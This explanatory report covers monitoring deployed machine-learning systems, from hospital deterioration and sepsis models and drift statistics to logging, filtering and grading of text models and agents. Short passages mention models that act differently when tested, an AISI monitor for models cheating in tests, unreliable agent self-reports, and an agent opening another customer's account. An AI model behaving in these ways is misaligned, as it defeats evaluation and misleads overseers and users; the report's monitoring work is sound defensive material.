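# Overseeing Machine-Learning Systems in Use: Monitoring, Restriction and the Capacity to Act

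## What does it mean to oversee a machine-learning system already in use?

Machine learning produces software whose behaviour comes from patterns in past data instead of rules written by a programmer. Banks use it to score loan applications, hospitals to estimate which patients are getting worse, and offices of all kinds to draft and summarise text. Organisations normally test such software before putting it to use. Overseeing it in use means checking whether it still behaves as intended, and restricting or stopping it when it does not. The repeated measurement this requires is called monitoring.

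### The system and the people around it

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that takes in numbers or words and returns a score or a piece of text. Its internal values, called weights, come from training on past data. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources, distinguishes the model from the machine-learning system around it. The system also includes the data feeds that supply the inputs, the software that runs the model and delivers its output, and the people who act on that output. The model is commonly a small part of the system. If a laboratory feed breaks overnight, the predictions can go wrong even though nobody has changed the model. The software may keep returning plausible numbers without an error message, which engineers call a silent failure.

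Hospital patients often show signs of decline hours before an emergency, and staff miss some of those signs. Since May 2025, Duke University Hospital in North Carolina has run a model that looks for them. According to DIHI, the Duke health system's innovation institute, the software pulls new data from the patient record every 20 minutes and estimates each patient's risk of deteriorating within the next 12 hours. If the risk exceeds a set threshold, the software pages a charge nurse on the hospital's response team, then sends no further page about that patient for six hours. At Duke Raleigh, a sister hospital, the nurse who receives the page reads the chart, examines the patient at the bedside and calls an emergency team if the decline has already begun.

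The system includes the nurse as well as the model. According to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, the death rate among high-risk patients at 11 New Jersey hospitals fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the hospitals introduced a similar model, the Epic Deterioration Index, and connected it to their rapid response teams. The researchers attributed the benefit to a combination of staff training, greater awareness and automatic alerts. A before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the benefit came from the model.

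Several organisations may be involved in one system. The developer, which European Union law calls the provider, builds the model or system. The deployer uses the system in its own work, whether it built or bought it. A vendor sells the deployer a finished product, often built on another developer's model. Stakeholders are everyone with an interest in how the system behaves, including its owner, staff, customers, regulators and the people it affects, such as patients in a hospital. Duke is both developer and deployer. Stanford's hospital chose a vendor's product, the Epic Deterioration Index, largely because it was easy to integrate and the supplier of the hospital's patient-record software already offered it (Stanford Medicine, 2023).

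These roles affect who knows what. In *Safe beyond sale*, Stein and Dunlop (2024) trace information along the supply chain, from the companies that host models, through the firms that build applications on them, to users and the people affected. They find that even developers and hosts hold only part of it. For example, a vendor does not know what happens at the bedside unless the hospital tells it.

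Researchers usually use "parameter" to mean a learned weight, but an operating parameter is a setting that governs how people use the system, such as a threshold, a rate limit or a permission. A deployer can change it without retraining anything. One example is Duke's six-hour pause between pages, which the hospital lengthened from four hours with the help of the nurses who carried the pagers. Another is the decision threshold, the score above which an output leads to an action. Stanford set its alert at 65 on the index's scale of 0 to 100, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors. Pennic (2026) reports in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* that the New Jersey hospitals counted patients as high-risk above 60. A patient scoring 62 would therefore have been high-risk in New Jersey but set off no alert at Stanford, even though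 the same model produced both scores.

### Six stages, followed through a hospital

Naveed and colleagues sort monitoring techniques into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond. The stages form a loop because a response changes the system, and someone must then define its normal behaviour again.

Alarms from Duke's model about patients are easy to confuse with alarms about the model itself, which are part of oversight. A page about a particular patient is the system's normal output. An example of monitoring is a message telling the model's owner that the number of pages has doubled since Monday.

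Defining means deciding in advance what to measure, what counts as normal and how large a departure deserves attention. Duke checked the model's predictions throughout 2024, before the first live page went out. Such a record can serve as a baseline, the behaviour measured at approval, which staff compare with later behaviour. At Duke Regional, a third hospital in the group, the team logged 119 notifications between January and March 2026 and began comparing them with emergency calls, transfers to intensive care and deaths. The thresholds there are meant to depend on that comparison and on how many pages the nurses can handle.

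Observing a system means collecting its inputs and scores, the pages it sends, and the patients' outcomes. Duke Raleigh's nursing leads, for instance, track the number of pages against the number of notes nurses write in response. A log of pages is not enough because it omits the patients the model missed, and there may be many. Warning scores in common use often detect fewer than 25% of deterioration events, according to *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*. The ground truth, which is the outcome that later shows whether an output was right, can also be misleading in a hospital. A nurse who answers a page promptly may prevent the event the model predicted, making a correct warning look like a false one.

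Detection means comparing the evidence with the baseline, often using a statistical test. If the number of pages doubles in a week, the test can show that something has changed, and perhaps that the system has drifted, meaning that its inputs, or how they relate to outcomes, have changed over time. It cannot show why, or whether any patient is worse off. The next step is notification, in which a person learns of the finding through an automatic message, a written report or a dashboard that they have to remember to open.

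During analysis, a person works out the cause. More pages could mean that a bad influenza season has made patients sicker, in which case the model is right. They could also mean that a data feed has broken or a laboratory has changed its tests. Raising the threshold would be a poor response to influenza, and it would hide a broken feed without fixing it.

The response might be to repair the feed, change a setting, retrain the model, return to an earlier version (a rollback) or take the system out of use (a halt). Naveed and colleagues count a technique as a response only if it changes the system or starts a change, so an alert alone does not qualify. A halt also requires a fallback to do the work in the meantime, such as more frequent rounds by nurses. Halting can itself do harm. NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, describes a randomised trial of a machine-learning warning system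 in 74 hospital units, in which 0.55% of patients died in hospital in units with the system and 0.95% in units without it. That system worked from nursing records and differs from Duke's, but the figures show what a hospital might lose by switching off a warning system that works.

Software already does much of the observing, detecting and notifying, but Naveed and colleagues found that setting up the monitors, investigating what they detect and responding to it still depend heavily on people.

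### Why testing before release is not enough

A test before release shows how a system performed on the test data and under the test conditions. Those conditions can change quickly once the system is in use, as they did in hospitals in the spring of 2020. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) examined a widely used model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in the three weeks before and the three weeks after the first Covid-19 cases. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the number of patients fell by 35%. Nurses at the University of Michigan reported too many alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts. The study did not measure the model's accuracy. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because the remaining patients were sicker on average, but they still added to the nurses' work.

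Most changes are more ordinary than a pandemic. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to simulate the use of a model that predicts death in hospital. At one hospital, doctors changed how often they ordered two blood tests, and the model's performance on patients with respiratory disease dropped by 0.12 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. When two other hospitals upgraded a different blood test, the researchers found no shift in the data. Models trained at teaching hospitals carried over to community hospitals, but not the other way round. It would probably have been hard to predict which of these changes would matter.

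Some systems also vary when nothing around them changes. The Epic index is a logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical formula, and always returns the same score for the same inputs, but text-generating models typically do not. AI agents, systems in which a model takes a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal, may also do the same task differently on a second attempt. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) gives this variability as one reason why even careful testing before release is not enough on its own. A test only samples the system's behaviour, and the sample may not be representative, because some models can now distinguish a test from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly, according to the International AI Safety Report, as cited in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging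 Risks* (2026).

Users are another source of surprises after release. They connect a model to a web browser or to another AI system, and Stein and Dunlop argue that nobody can anticipate all such uses beforehand. Employees who have approved tools also use AI services through personal accounts, where their employer cannot see what they do. In hospitals, the most common surprise may be staff fatigue. Before its current model, Duke automated an older warning score, which failed to reduce deaths or unexpected transfers to intensive care and left nurses with alarm fatigue. A test on past records would not have revealed the fatigue, because those records don't show how nurses would respond to the alarms.

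### What practitioners told NIST

Rao and colleagues produced the broadest recent survey of these difficulties, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026 as AI 800-4. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. The team sorted what it heard and read into six categories of monitoring, each with a question. The last column of the table below applies these questions to the hospital model.

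| Category | Question | For the hospital model |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Do the high scores still go to the patients who deteriorate? |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Do new data arrive every 20 minutes, and do the pages go out? |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its quality high? | Do nurses understand the pages and still answer them? |
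| Security | Is the system secure against attack and misuse? | Could an intruder alter the data feed or block a page? |
| Compliance | Does the system follow the relevant rules? | Does the handling of patient records respect privacy law? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Do fewer patients die, and do all groups benefit? |

A hospital could do well on one row and badly on the next if its pages always go out on time but are about the wrong patients. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the published papers, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the subject.

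Five groups of obstacles affect all the categories. Trusted methods and tools are scarce, practitioners have no agreed standards, and a measure that suits one use may be worthless in another. Visibility is poor, especially into bought products. One participant said of outside suppliers' applications, "we just don't have visibility into what they will do with our data". Vendors add features faster than deployers can work out how to monitor them. Incentives and organisational culture often discourage monitoring, because there is competitive pressure to release quickly and little reward for reporting an incident. Monitoring also requires money and qualified staff.

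Rao and colleagues provide a valuable list of the obstacles that experienced people face. They did not set out to validate any method of monitoring, and they describe validated methods as still at an early stage. Their material also does not show how common each obstacle is. Two of the workshops were by invitation, and the organisers worked from notes instead of recordings. The findings apply most closely to advanced text-generating and similar systems, and less to a formula that scores patients.

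### Seeing, deciding and acting

Overseeing a machine-learning system in use requires the separate abilities to see a problem, decide what to do about it and act on that decision. Monitoring tools help with the first, but they cannot settle two points raised at the workshops. One participant found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected", and another asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

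To see how a system is performing, overseers need data on its inputs and outputs, a baseline and, eventually, data on outcomes. To decide what to do, they need a standard and a person with authority. The firmest standard is a trigger, a measured condition set in advance under which someone must review the system, tighten its settings or halt it. To act, they need a control that works, such as a threshold the deployer can raise or an alert it can switch off, and a fallback for people who still need the service.

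An organisation can easily have one of these abilities and lack another. A hospital's data analyst may notice that the number of alerts has doubled but have no authority to change the alert threshold. The medical director may have that authority but find that the vendor's product can only be turned on or off. At Michigan in 2020, nurses noticed the problem, and the hospital stopped the alerts between three and four weeks after its first Covid-19 admission. Wong and colleagues concluded that any health system using AI in clinical care has a responsibility to be able to assess and disable such alerts quickly.

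## How can an organisation tell that a predictive model has stopped working as intended?

Failures of a predictive model can take anywhere from minutes to months to show up. A broken laboratory feed leaves gaps in the data the same morning, but a fall in accuracy becomes visible only after the predicted events have had time to happen. Organisations therefore start with checks that need only the model's inputs. They then compare inputs and scores with the baseline, and measure performance once outcomes arrive. Measuring performance by subgroup needs the most data, because each group must have enough outcomes.

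### Checking the inputs

The simplest checks test whether each input is present, recent and in the expected form. A rule might reject a body temperature of 98 in a field that expects degrees Celsius, or raise an alarm when the share of patients without a blood pressure reading jumps from 2% to 40%. Rules are also needed for changed codes, because if a hospital replaces a diagnosis code, a model trained on the old one may treat the condition as absent. Naveed and colleagues describe a subtler fault, training-serving skew, in which the live software prepares an input differently from the software that prepared the training data.

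Missing values can easily cause a silent failure. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a model at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group. Their software treated a blank entry for oxygen delivery as "room air", meaning the patient was breathing without extra oxygen. That is reasonable if staff mostly fill in this entry for patients who need extra oxygen. But if the oxygen feed failed, the same rule would make every patient appear to be on room air, and some of the sickest would probably get lower scores.

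An input's meaning can also change while its values remain complete and plausible. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes how Clalit Health Services in Israel used a model with 48 inputs to decide which chronic patients nurses should follow up first. After March 2023, its laboratories used a new kit to measure LDH, an enzyme in the blood, and the recorded values gradually shifted. Clalit detected the change by monitoring the model's inputs. The team then re-ran the model at three-month intervals, with and without a correction to the LDH values, to see how much the predictions changed. This comparison needs no outcome data, so it is a quick way to judge whether a shift deserves attention.

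Staff can learn of some changes before any software detects them. For example, somebody at a laboratory usually knows when a new test kit is coming. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, suggest that the people responsible for a hospital's models subscribe to the hospital's mailing lists and keep up with policy changes.

### The population stability index

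Data can pass every check on individual values and still come from a different population. To detect this, staff compare the distribution of an input, or of the model's scores, with the distribution at approval. Lenders often use the population stability index (PSI). They divide the scores into bins and work out the share of cases in each bin at baseline (e, for "expected") and now (a, for "actual"). The index is a sum over the bins:

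PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a/e)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The two factors always have the same sign, so no term is negative and a rise in one bin cannot cancel a fall in another. Suppose a bank's applicants fell evenly into four score bands at approval, and the shares are now 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%.

| Score band | Baseline (e) | Now (a) | a − e | ln(a/e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.470 | 0.071 |
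| Second | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.182 | 0.009 |
| Third | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.011 |
| Highest | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.15 | −0.916 | 0.137 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | | about 0.23 |

By convention, a value below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a moderate shift that someone should look into, and anything higher means a major shift. Some teams set the upper threshold at 0.2, so the bank's 0.23 is moderate under one convention and major under the other. Neither threshold is based on evidence about how much drift harms a given model.

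The value also depends on the number of bins and cases. When the baseline sample is large and nothing has changed, chance alone produces an average value of roughly the number of bins minus one, divided by the number of new cases. With ten bins and 100 new cases, that average is 0.09, and about a third of such samples would exceed 0.1. This is a particular problem for small deployers. With a million cases, even a tiny, unimportant shift would be highly statistically significant.

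The index also does not show the direction of a change. If the bank's shares of applicants in the four bins had moved to 10, 20, 30 and 40%, the index would still be 0.23, although the applicants would have moved to the opposite end of the scale. Someone has to look at the bins as well as the total to see which way the applicants moved.

*Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems*, a European training text, divides drift detection into four steps: choose the time windows, summarise the data in each, calculate the distance between the summaries, and correct for chance. A team that relies on the conventional cut-offs skips the last step. A permutation test is one way to correct for chance. The software mixes the old and new cases, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates the distance. After a thousand repetitions, the team can see how often chance produces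 a distance as large as the one between the actual old and new cases.

### Control charts

A monthly comparison can miss a small, persistent change. Factories have long used control charts to catch such changes in their products, and Feng and colleagues show how hospitals can use them to monitor models. The simplest type, the Shewhart chart, raises an alarm when a single value falls outside fixed limits, so it works well for isolated outliers. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small departures from the expected value and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit.

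Suppose a model normally sends 20 pages a day, with a standard deviation of 4, and the hospital wants to know if the average rises by 4 or more. It sets an allowance of half that rise, or 2 pages. Each day the software subtracts 22 (the normal 20 plus the allowance) from the number of pages and adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, the software resets it to zero so that quiet weeks do not delay the detection of a later rise. The alarm goes off when the total passes a limit, here 16, or four standard deviations.

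| Day | Pages | Pages minus 22 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 24 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 27 | 5 | 10 |
| 4 | 23 | 1 | 11 |
| 5 | 26 | 4 | 15 |
| 6 | 25 | 3 | 18 (alarm) |

None of these days looks alarming on its own. A Shewhart chart with the usual limit of three standard deviations would signal only on a day with more than 32 pages. The hospital runs a second chart in the other direction to detect a fall in pages.

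A higher limit gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change. If the daily counts are independent and follow a bell curve, a limit of 16 gives a false alarm about once in 11 months on average and catches a true rise of 4 pages in about eight days. A limit of 20 gives a false alarm about once in two and a half years and catches the same rise in about ten days. Real counts fit these assumptions less well. Where they vary with the season or the day of the week, Feng and colleagues recommend predicting the expected count first and charting the difference between the actual and expected counts.

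Charting more inputs produces more false alarms. If a team charts 48 inputs separately and each chart has a 5% chance of a false alarm over some period, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 91%, assuming the inputs vary independently. Charts that combine several inputs reduce the number of alarms, but with very many inputs they too can produce false alarms or miss real changes. Feng and colleagues advise paying most attention to the inputs that carry the most weight in the model.

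### Different patients, or a different relation

Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish data drift, a change in the inputs, from concept drift, a change in how the inputs relate to outcomes. If a hospital starts admitting older patients, the inputs change, but a given set of readings may still carry the same risk. If doctors adopt a better treatment for low blood pressure, the same readings lead to fewer emergencies, and the model's predictions become too high even though its inputs look normal.

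Data drift and concept drift call for different responses. If patients become older, a model may still predict well for them if its training data included enough older patients. A change in the relation between inputs and outcomes usually means that someone must update the model. Data drift is much easier to detect because, unlike concept drift, it can be detected before outcomes are known.

A fall in accuracy does not show whether the inputs have changed or their relation to the outcome has, since either can cause it. Feng and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulated model that forecasts blood pressure from a patient's starting pressure and heart rate. At the 30th patient, they made a small change to the average starting pressure and a larger one to the relation between the inputs and the outcome. They kept charts of both inputs and of the forecast errors, and the alarm came at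 the 35th patient. This was an easy case, with only two inputs, a known starting point and a forecast only 15 minutes ahead.

More elaborate methods fit a new model to the data after a suspected change and compare it with the original. If the two give much the same predictions for the same patients, the relation between inputs and outcome has held, and the cause is probably a change in the mix of patients. Tracking how much each input contributes to the scores is a popular shortcut, but Feng and colleagues warn against reading too much into it, because an input's contribution can rise when its values shift, even if the input has become a worse guide to the outcome.

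### Performance against outcomes: the Epic sepsis model

The most direct test is to compare the model's predictions with what happened. Sensitivity is the share of actual events that the model flagged, and positive predictive value is the share of flags that were correct. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the event scored higher than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed rates, so about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% should have the event.

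By 2021, hundreds of US hospitals had adopted a sepsis model from Epic, a supplier of patient-record software. That year, researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of it, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, covering 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUROC was 0.63, well below the developer's figures. It flagged 18% of all patients and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, or 67%. By those counts, about one flag in eight was correct. Drift monitoring does not detect this kind of failure, because it compares a model with its own past, and a model that performs poorly from the first day can be stable.

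Part of the disagreement with Epic was about what counts as sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but thought its definition of sepsis, based on billing codes, was imprecise and had little clinical meaning. Later work mostly supported the low figure. TechTarget reports that researchers at Northwell Health reviewed 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering 2.3 million patients, and found that the sepsis model averaged 0.65. The Epic Deterioration Index, which Stanford and the New Jersey hospitals use, averaged 0.79. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a follow-up study, which found that the sepsis model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients.

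Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tracked the new version at four US health systems from the day it went live, over 227,091 patient visits. The old version kept running in the background, so they could compare the two on the same patients. The new version did better at all four systems, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version.

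Hospitals varied widely around the averages. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed one of 37, so neither could safely have used the other's threshold. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The test also left out some cases, which a hospital that looked only at the AUROC would not know about. Epic advises against relying on first-hour scores for patients who have no blood count yet, and 10 to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, developed during that time.

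Dutta and colleagues show how much the result depends on the definition of ground truth. They ran the second version on 198,494 visits between March and August 2024, storing its scores without showing them to doctors. They then applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same visits.

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
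| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

The gap between 0.94 and 0.85 is large enough to look like serious drift. A hospital that changed its definition between reviews could easily mistake the effect of that change for a failing model, or miss a real failure that the change concealed.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

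When a model predicts survival over 30 days, staff must wait a month for the first results, and then need enough of them to see a pattern. Feng and colleagues propose using an earlier measure as a substitute, such as how well the same scores predict survival over five days. It can be imperfect, because a false alarm leads only to an investigation. A silent trial like the one in Boston lets a hospital collect outcomes before anyone relies on the model. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* notes that the length of a silent trial depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts.

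Other outcomes never become known. A bank that uses a model to screen loan applicants can measure how many approved borrowers default, but not how many rejected applicants would have repaid. To estimate this, it could approve a small random sample of applicants below the model's threshold and track their repayments, at the cost of some bad loans.

Until outcomes come in, many organisations use drift in inputs and scores as a proxy for performance, though several of the follow-up studies below show that it is an imperfect one. Monitoring drift can also be useful when outcomes are available. The European training text cites research in which a dedicated drift detector caught a large shift caused by Covid-19 that tracking overall accuracy alone missed.

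### When a warning prevents the event

Outcomes can mislead even when they arrive promptly, because people act on the predictions. Suppose a model issues warnings for 100 patients, 30 of whom would deteriorate without help. If nurses prevent 15 of the 30 emergencies, the records show 15 correct warnings and 85 false ones. If the nurses improve and prevent 20, the records show only 10 correct warnings, and the model appears to have got worse although it has not changed. Feng and colleagues point out that the more effective a system is, the faster its performance will seem to decay. Retraining on these records would make matters worse, because the new model would learn that the warning signs are often harmless.

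A model's alerts can also make it look more accurate than it is. A sepsis alert may prompt a doctor to order blood cultures and antibiotics. Those orders are part of how a case is identified under the Sepsis-3 definition, so the alert helps to produce the record used to confirm it. Wong and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing sepsis rates before and after the new version was introduced, and found no significant difference. That makes a large distortion less likely, although all four sites had already been using alerts from the old version.

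Staff also influence the scores. An order for a lactic acid test often means that a doctor already suspects sepsis. When Dutta and colleagues kept only the scores from before that order, the AUROC under the Sepsis-3 definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Some of the model's apparent predictive accuracy therefore came from scores produced after doctors had begun to act.

Statistically, the cleanest remedy is to withhold the predictions for a random group of patients and compare outcomes, but many hospitals would find it hard to justify withholding a warning they believe in. The alternative is to estimate what would have happened without treatment, which requires strong assumptions that must hold for as long as the monitoring runs. Feng and colleagues concluded that no definitive solution existed. A hospital can at least record who received a warning, what staff did about it and when, so that an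 apparently false alarm followed by treatment does not automatically count against the model.

### Performance by subgroup

A model's overall performance score can look good because most cases are easy. In the Boston data, 68% of visits were by people the emergency department sent home. Hardly any of them had sepsis, so they were easy to separate from very sick patients. The AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital. A change in the mix of visits could therefore be enough to move the overall AUROC.

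Gaps in a model's performance between groups of people can also change over time. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, built models on US veterans' surgery records from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. They then tested the models on more than 1.5 million operations, every quarter from 2014 to 2023, separately for men and women and for Black and White patients. The gaps between groups shifted over the decade. These were research models that no hospital used.

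The researchers recalibrated each model whenever its predictions drifted for the population as a whole, which happened twice for the mortality model and six times for the readmission model. Some of these updates narrowed the gaps between groups and others widened them. An organisation that checks only overall performance after an update would not notice that it had made the model worse for one group.

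Performance is harder to measure in small groups. Women made up only 7.6% of the operations in 2013. In that year's test data, the model caught a smaller share of pneumonia cases in women than in men. The gap was 18 percentage points, but it could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 34 points. A quarterly figure this uncertain could swing widely without any real change, so it makes sense to pool several quarters before drawing conclusions about a small group.

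### Deployed models followed over time

The largest recent follow-up examined the Care Assessment Needs score, which the US Veterans Health Administration (VA) calculates weekly for primary care patients to estimate their risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. The VA trained the version studied on data from 2016 and began using it in January 2019. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, applied the original formula to 7.2 million veterans, using scores from 2016 to 2020 and outcomes up to 2021. The scores for the years before 2019 were therefore reconstructed.

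The researchers focused on patients at or above the 90th percentile of risk, a threshold that several VA operations use. The share of these patients who were later admitted to hospital or died fell from 18.3% at the start to 14.3% by the end. The researchers put the increase in false positives at 18,288. They found no significant drift between 2016 and 2018, and the clearest changes came with the pandemic. The drift made a VA quality measure, the share of high-risk veterans who receive palliative care, less reliable because fewer of the people it counted were truly at high risk.

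Judging by the published counts, most of this decline probably had little to do with how well the formula ranked patients. The share of veterans who had the event fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, perhaps partly because people avoided hospitals during the pandemic. The percentile threshold flagged a tenth of patients regardless of how many were in danger, and the formula caught about 48% of the events in both the first and the last year. With a fifth fewer events and the same number of people flagged, the share of correct flags had to fall by about a fifth, which accounts for almost the whole decline. A threshold set at a fixed level of risk might have served the VA better than a new model.

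Drift in the inputs would have been a poor guide to why the model's performance drifted. Kolla and colleagues found marked shifts in 19 input variables, including telephone consultations, office visits and blood pressure. When they retrained the model without the shifted inputs, its performance drifted just as much. An alarm about office visits would have correctly identified a shift, but fixing that input would not have reduced the drift in performance.

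Other follow-ups found less change. Dutta and colleagues calculated performance each week and detected no drift, but they covered only five and a half months. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* followed a model that predicts death after surgery and found a statistically significant but modest fall in AUROC. The model was trained on both inpatients and outpatients but tested live on inpatients, so the fall may reflect patients whose outcomes are harder to predict more than the passage of time. A widely quoted analysis found that performance declined in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets. *High Time for Pathology AI* cautions that this figure does not estimate how many tools will deteriorate in practice, and describes decline over time as a risk that may or may not materialise.

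Even widespread drift can do limited damage to a model's performance. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* examined intensive care records from Silesia, Poland, between 2010 and 2020. After adjustment for other factors, 15 of 37 associations between patient characteristics and death differed significantly between earlier and later years. A model fitted to the earlier years still ranked later patients by risk about as well as before, because the changes partly offset one another. Its predicted risks of death became too high towards the end of the period, but staff can correct this by adjusting the baseline risk without rebuilding the model.

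A model's predictions can become less accurate while the measure people watch stays stable. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* tested a model of severe tooth loss, built on a US health survey from 2016, on later rounds of the same survey. By 2024 the AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks people by risk, had fallen only from 0.86 to 0.85. But while the number of actual cases almost exactly matched the number predicted in 2016, by 2024 there were only 79 for every 100 predicted. A health service that used the model only to decide whom to see first would hardly have noticed the change, but one that used it to decide how many dentists to hire would have hired too many.

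## How are text-generating models and AI agents monitored in use?

The methods for predictive models depend on comparing a score with an eventual outcome, but a text-generating model returns sentences. If a customer asks a shop's chatbot how to return a kettle, hundreds of different replies would be acceptable, and usually no later record shows whether the reply given was right. Rao and colleagues list the shortage of reliable reference answers as a barrier to checking whether such systems still work.

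A team can still track response times, error rates and costs on a control chart. It can also convert text into embeddings, lists of numbers that place passages with similar meanings close together, and compare this month's embeddings with the baseline. A shift means that customers are asking about different things or that the replies have changed, but it does not show whether the replies are correct.

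The same request can also produce a good answer one day and a bad one the next, so a single bad answer does not mean that the system has changed. If an agent mishandles a particular request in 5% of attempts, a tester who tries it ten times has about a 60% chance of seeing no mistake. Monitoring therefore has to estimate how often a failure occurs, which takes many cases.

An agent's final answer can be correct even when the steps leading to it were faulty. Naveed and colleagues list problems a person would miss by reading only the agent's last message: loops, needless tool calls, invalid inputs to a tool, half-finished tasks, and right answers reached through unsafe actions. For example, an agent might pay a customer a refund the shop owed, but open someone else's account in the process.

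### Logs and traces

The simplest record is a log of each request and response, with the time and the model version. Someone investigating a complaint can read what the customer asked and what the model replied, but not what happened in between or afterwards. Many chatbots first search the company's documents and pass what they find to the model, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. If a reply gives an outdated returns deadline, the investigator needs a log of the retrieved passages to tell whether the search found the wrong document or the model misread the right one.

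For an agent, engineers record a trace, the sequence of its steps, tool calls and outputs. They give each task a run number and attach it to every step so they can reassemble the sequence later. Reassembling it is difficult when the steps run on different computers, and participants in NIST's workshops described problems with logging across such systems. A trace also omits anything the agent does through an unlogged tool. The software that carries out the tool calls should write the trace, because an agent's own account of its work may be wrong.

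Storing the records costs money, and connecting every tool to the logging software takes engineers' time. The responsibility for keeping so much private text safe may be a larger burden.

### Filters and graders

A rule-based filter compares text or a tool call with fixed patterns. It might reject a reply that contains a payment card number, or a refund larger than the order. Filters are fast, need little computing power, and can block a reply before the customer sees it. But they cannot judge meaning, so they miss errors that match no forbidden pattern, such as a wrong returns deadline.

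Trained classifiers, models that sort text into categories, can cover more than fixed rules but still make mistakes. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) examined the classifiers that the AI developer Anthropic uses to detect harmful conversations with its model Claude. The classifiers often wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, possibly because CVs contain so much personal information. They also wrongly flagged the combat statistics of creatures in the game Dungeons & Dragons.

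A deployer can use a second language model as a grader to judge meaning in large numbers of conversations. The grader receives a conversation or trace and written criteria, such as whether the reply agrees with the attached returns policy, and returns a score or verdict. In the sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, graders were a prominent method for checking replies and traces, and the only method for checking a model's written reasoning.

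Graders make mistakes too, so the number of replies they flag is not the number of bad replies. Suppose 2% of 10,000 replies are wrong. A grader that catches 80% of wrong replies and mistakenly flags 3% of correct ones would flag 160 wrong replies and 294 correct ones. About two-thirds of its flags would be false alarms, and the flagged share, 4.54%, would be more than double the true error rate. If people have labelled a set of replies by hand, the team can measure how often the grader makes each kind of mistake and correct for it:

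estimated error rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

In this case, (0.0454 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03) gives 0.02, the true rate. The correction depends on accurate labels. If the false-flag rate were 4% rather than 3%, the same number of flags would mean an error rate of about 0.7%. The team also has to repeat the labelling when the grader, its criteria or the kind of conversation changes.

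The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly checked a monitor that looks for cheating by models during AISI's tests. Staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much cheating it missed by running it on examples that people had identified. AISI treats the monitor's counts of cheating as lower bounds.

Grading each output requires another model run, and long agent traces cost more to grade than short replies. Teams can save money by grading only a sample, or by training a smaller model to imitate the larger grader. If the grader has to approve an action before the agent takes it, the customer also has to wait. A grader may also have the same knowledge gaps as the model it checks, particularly if the two are versions of the same model.

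### Reviewers and users

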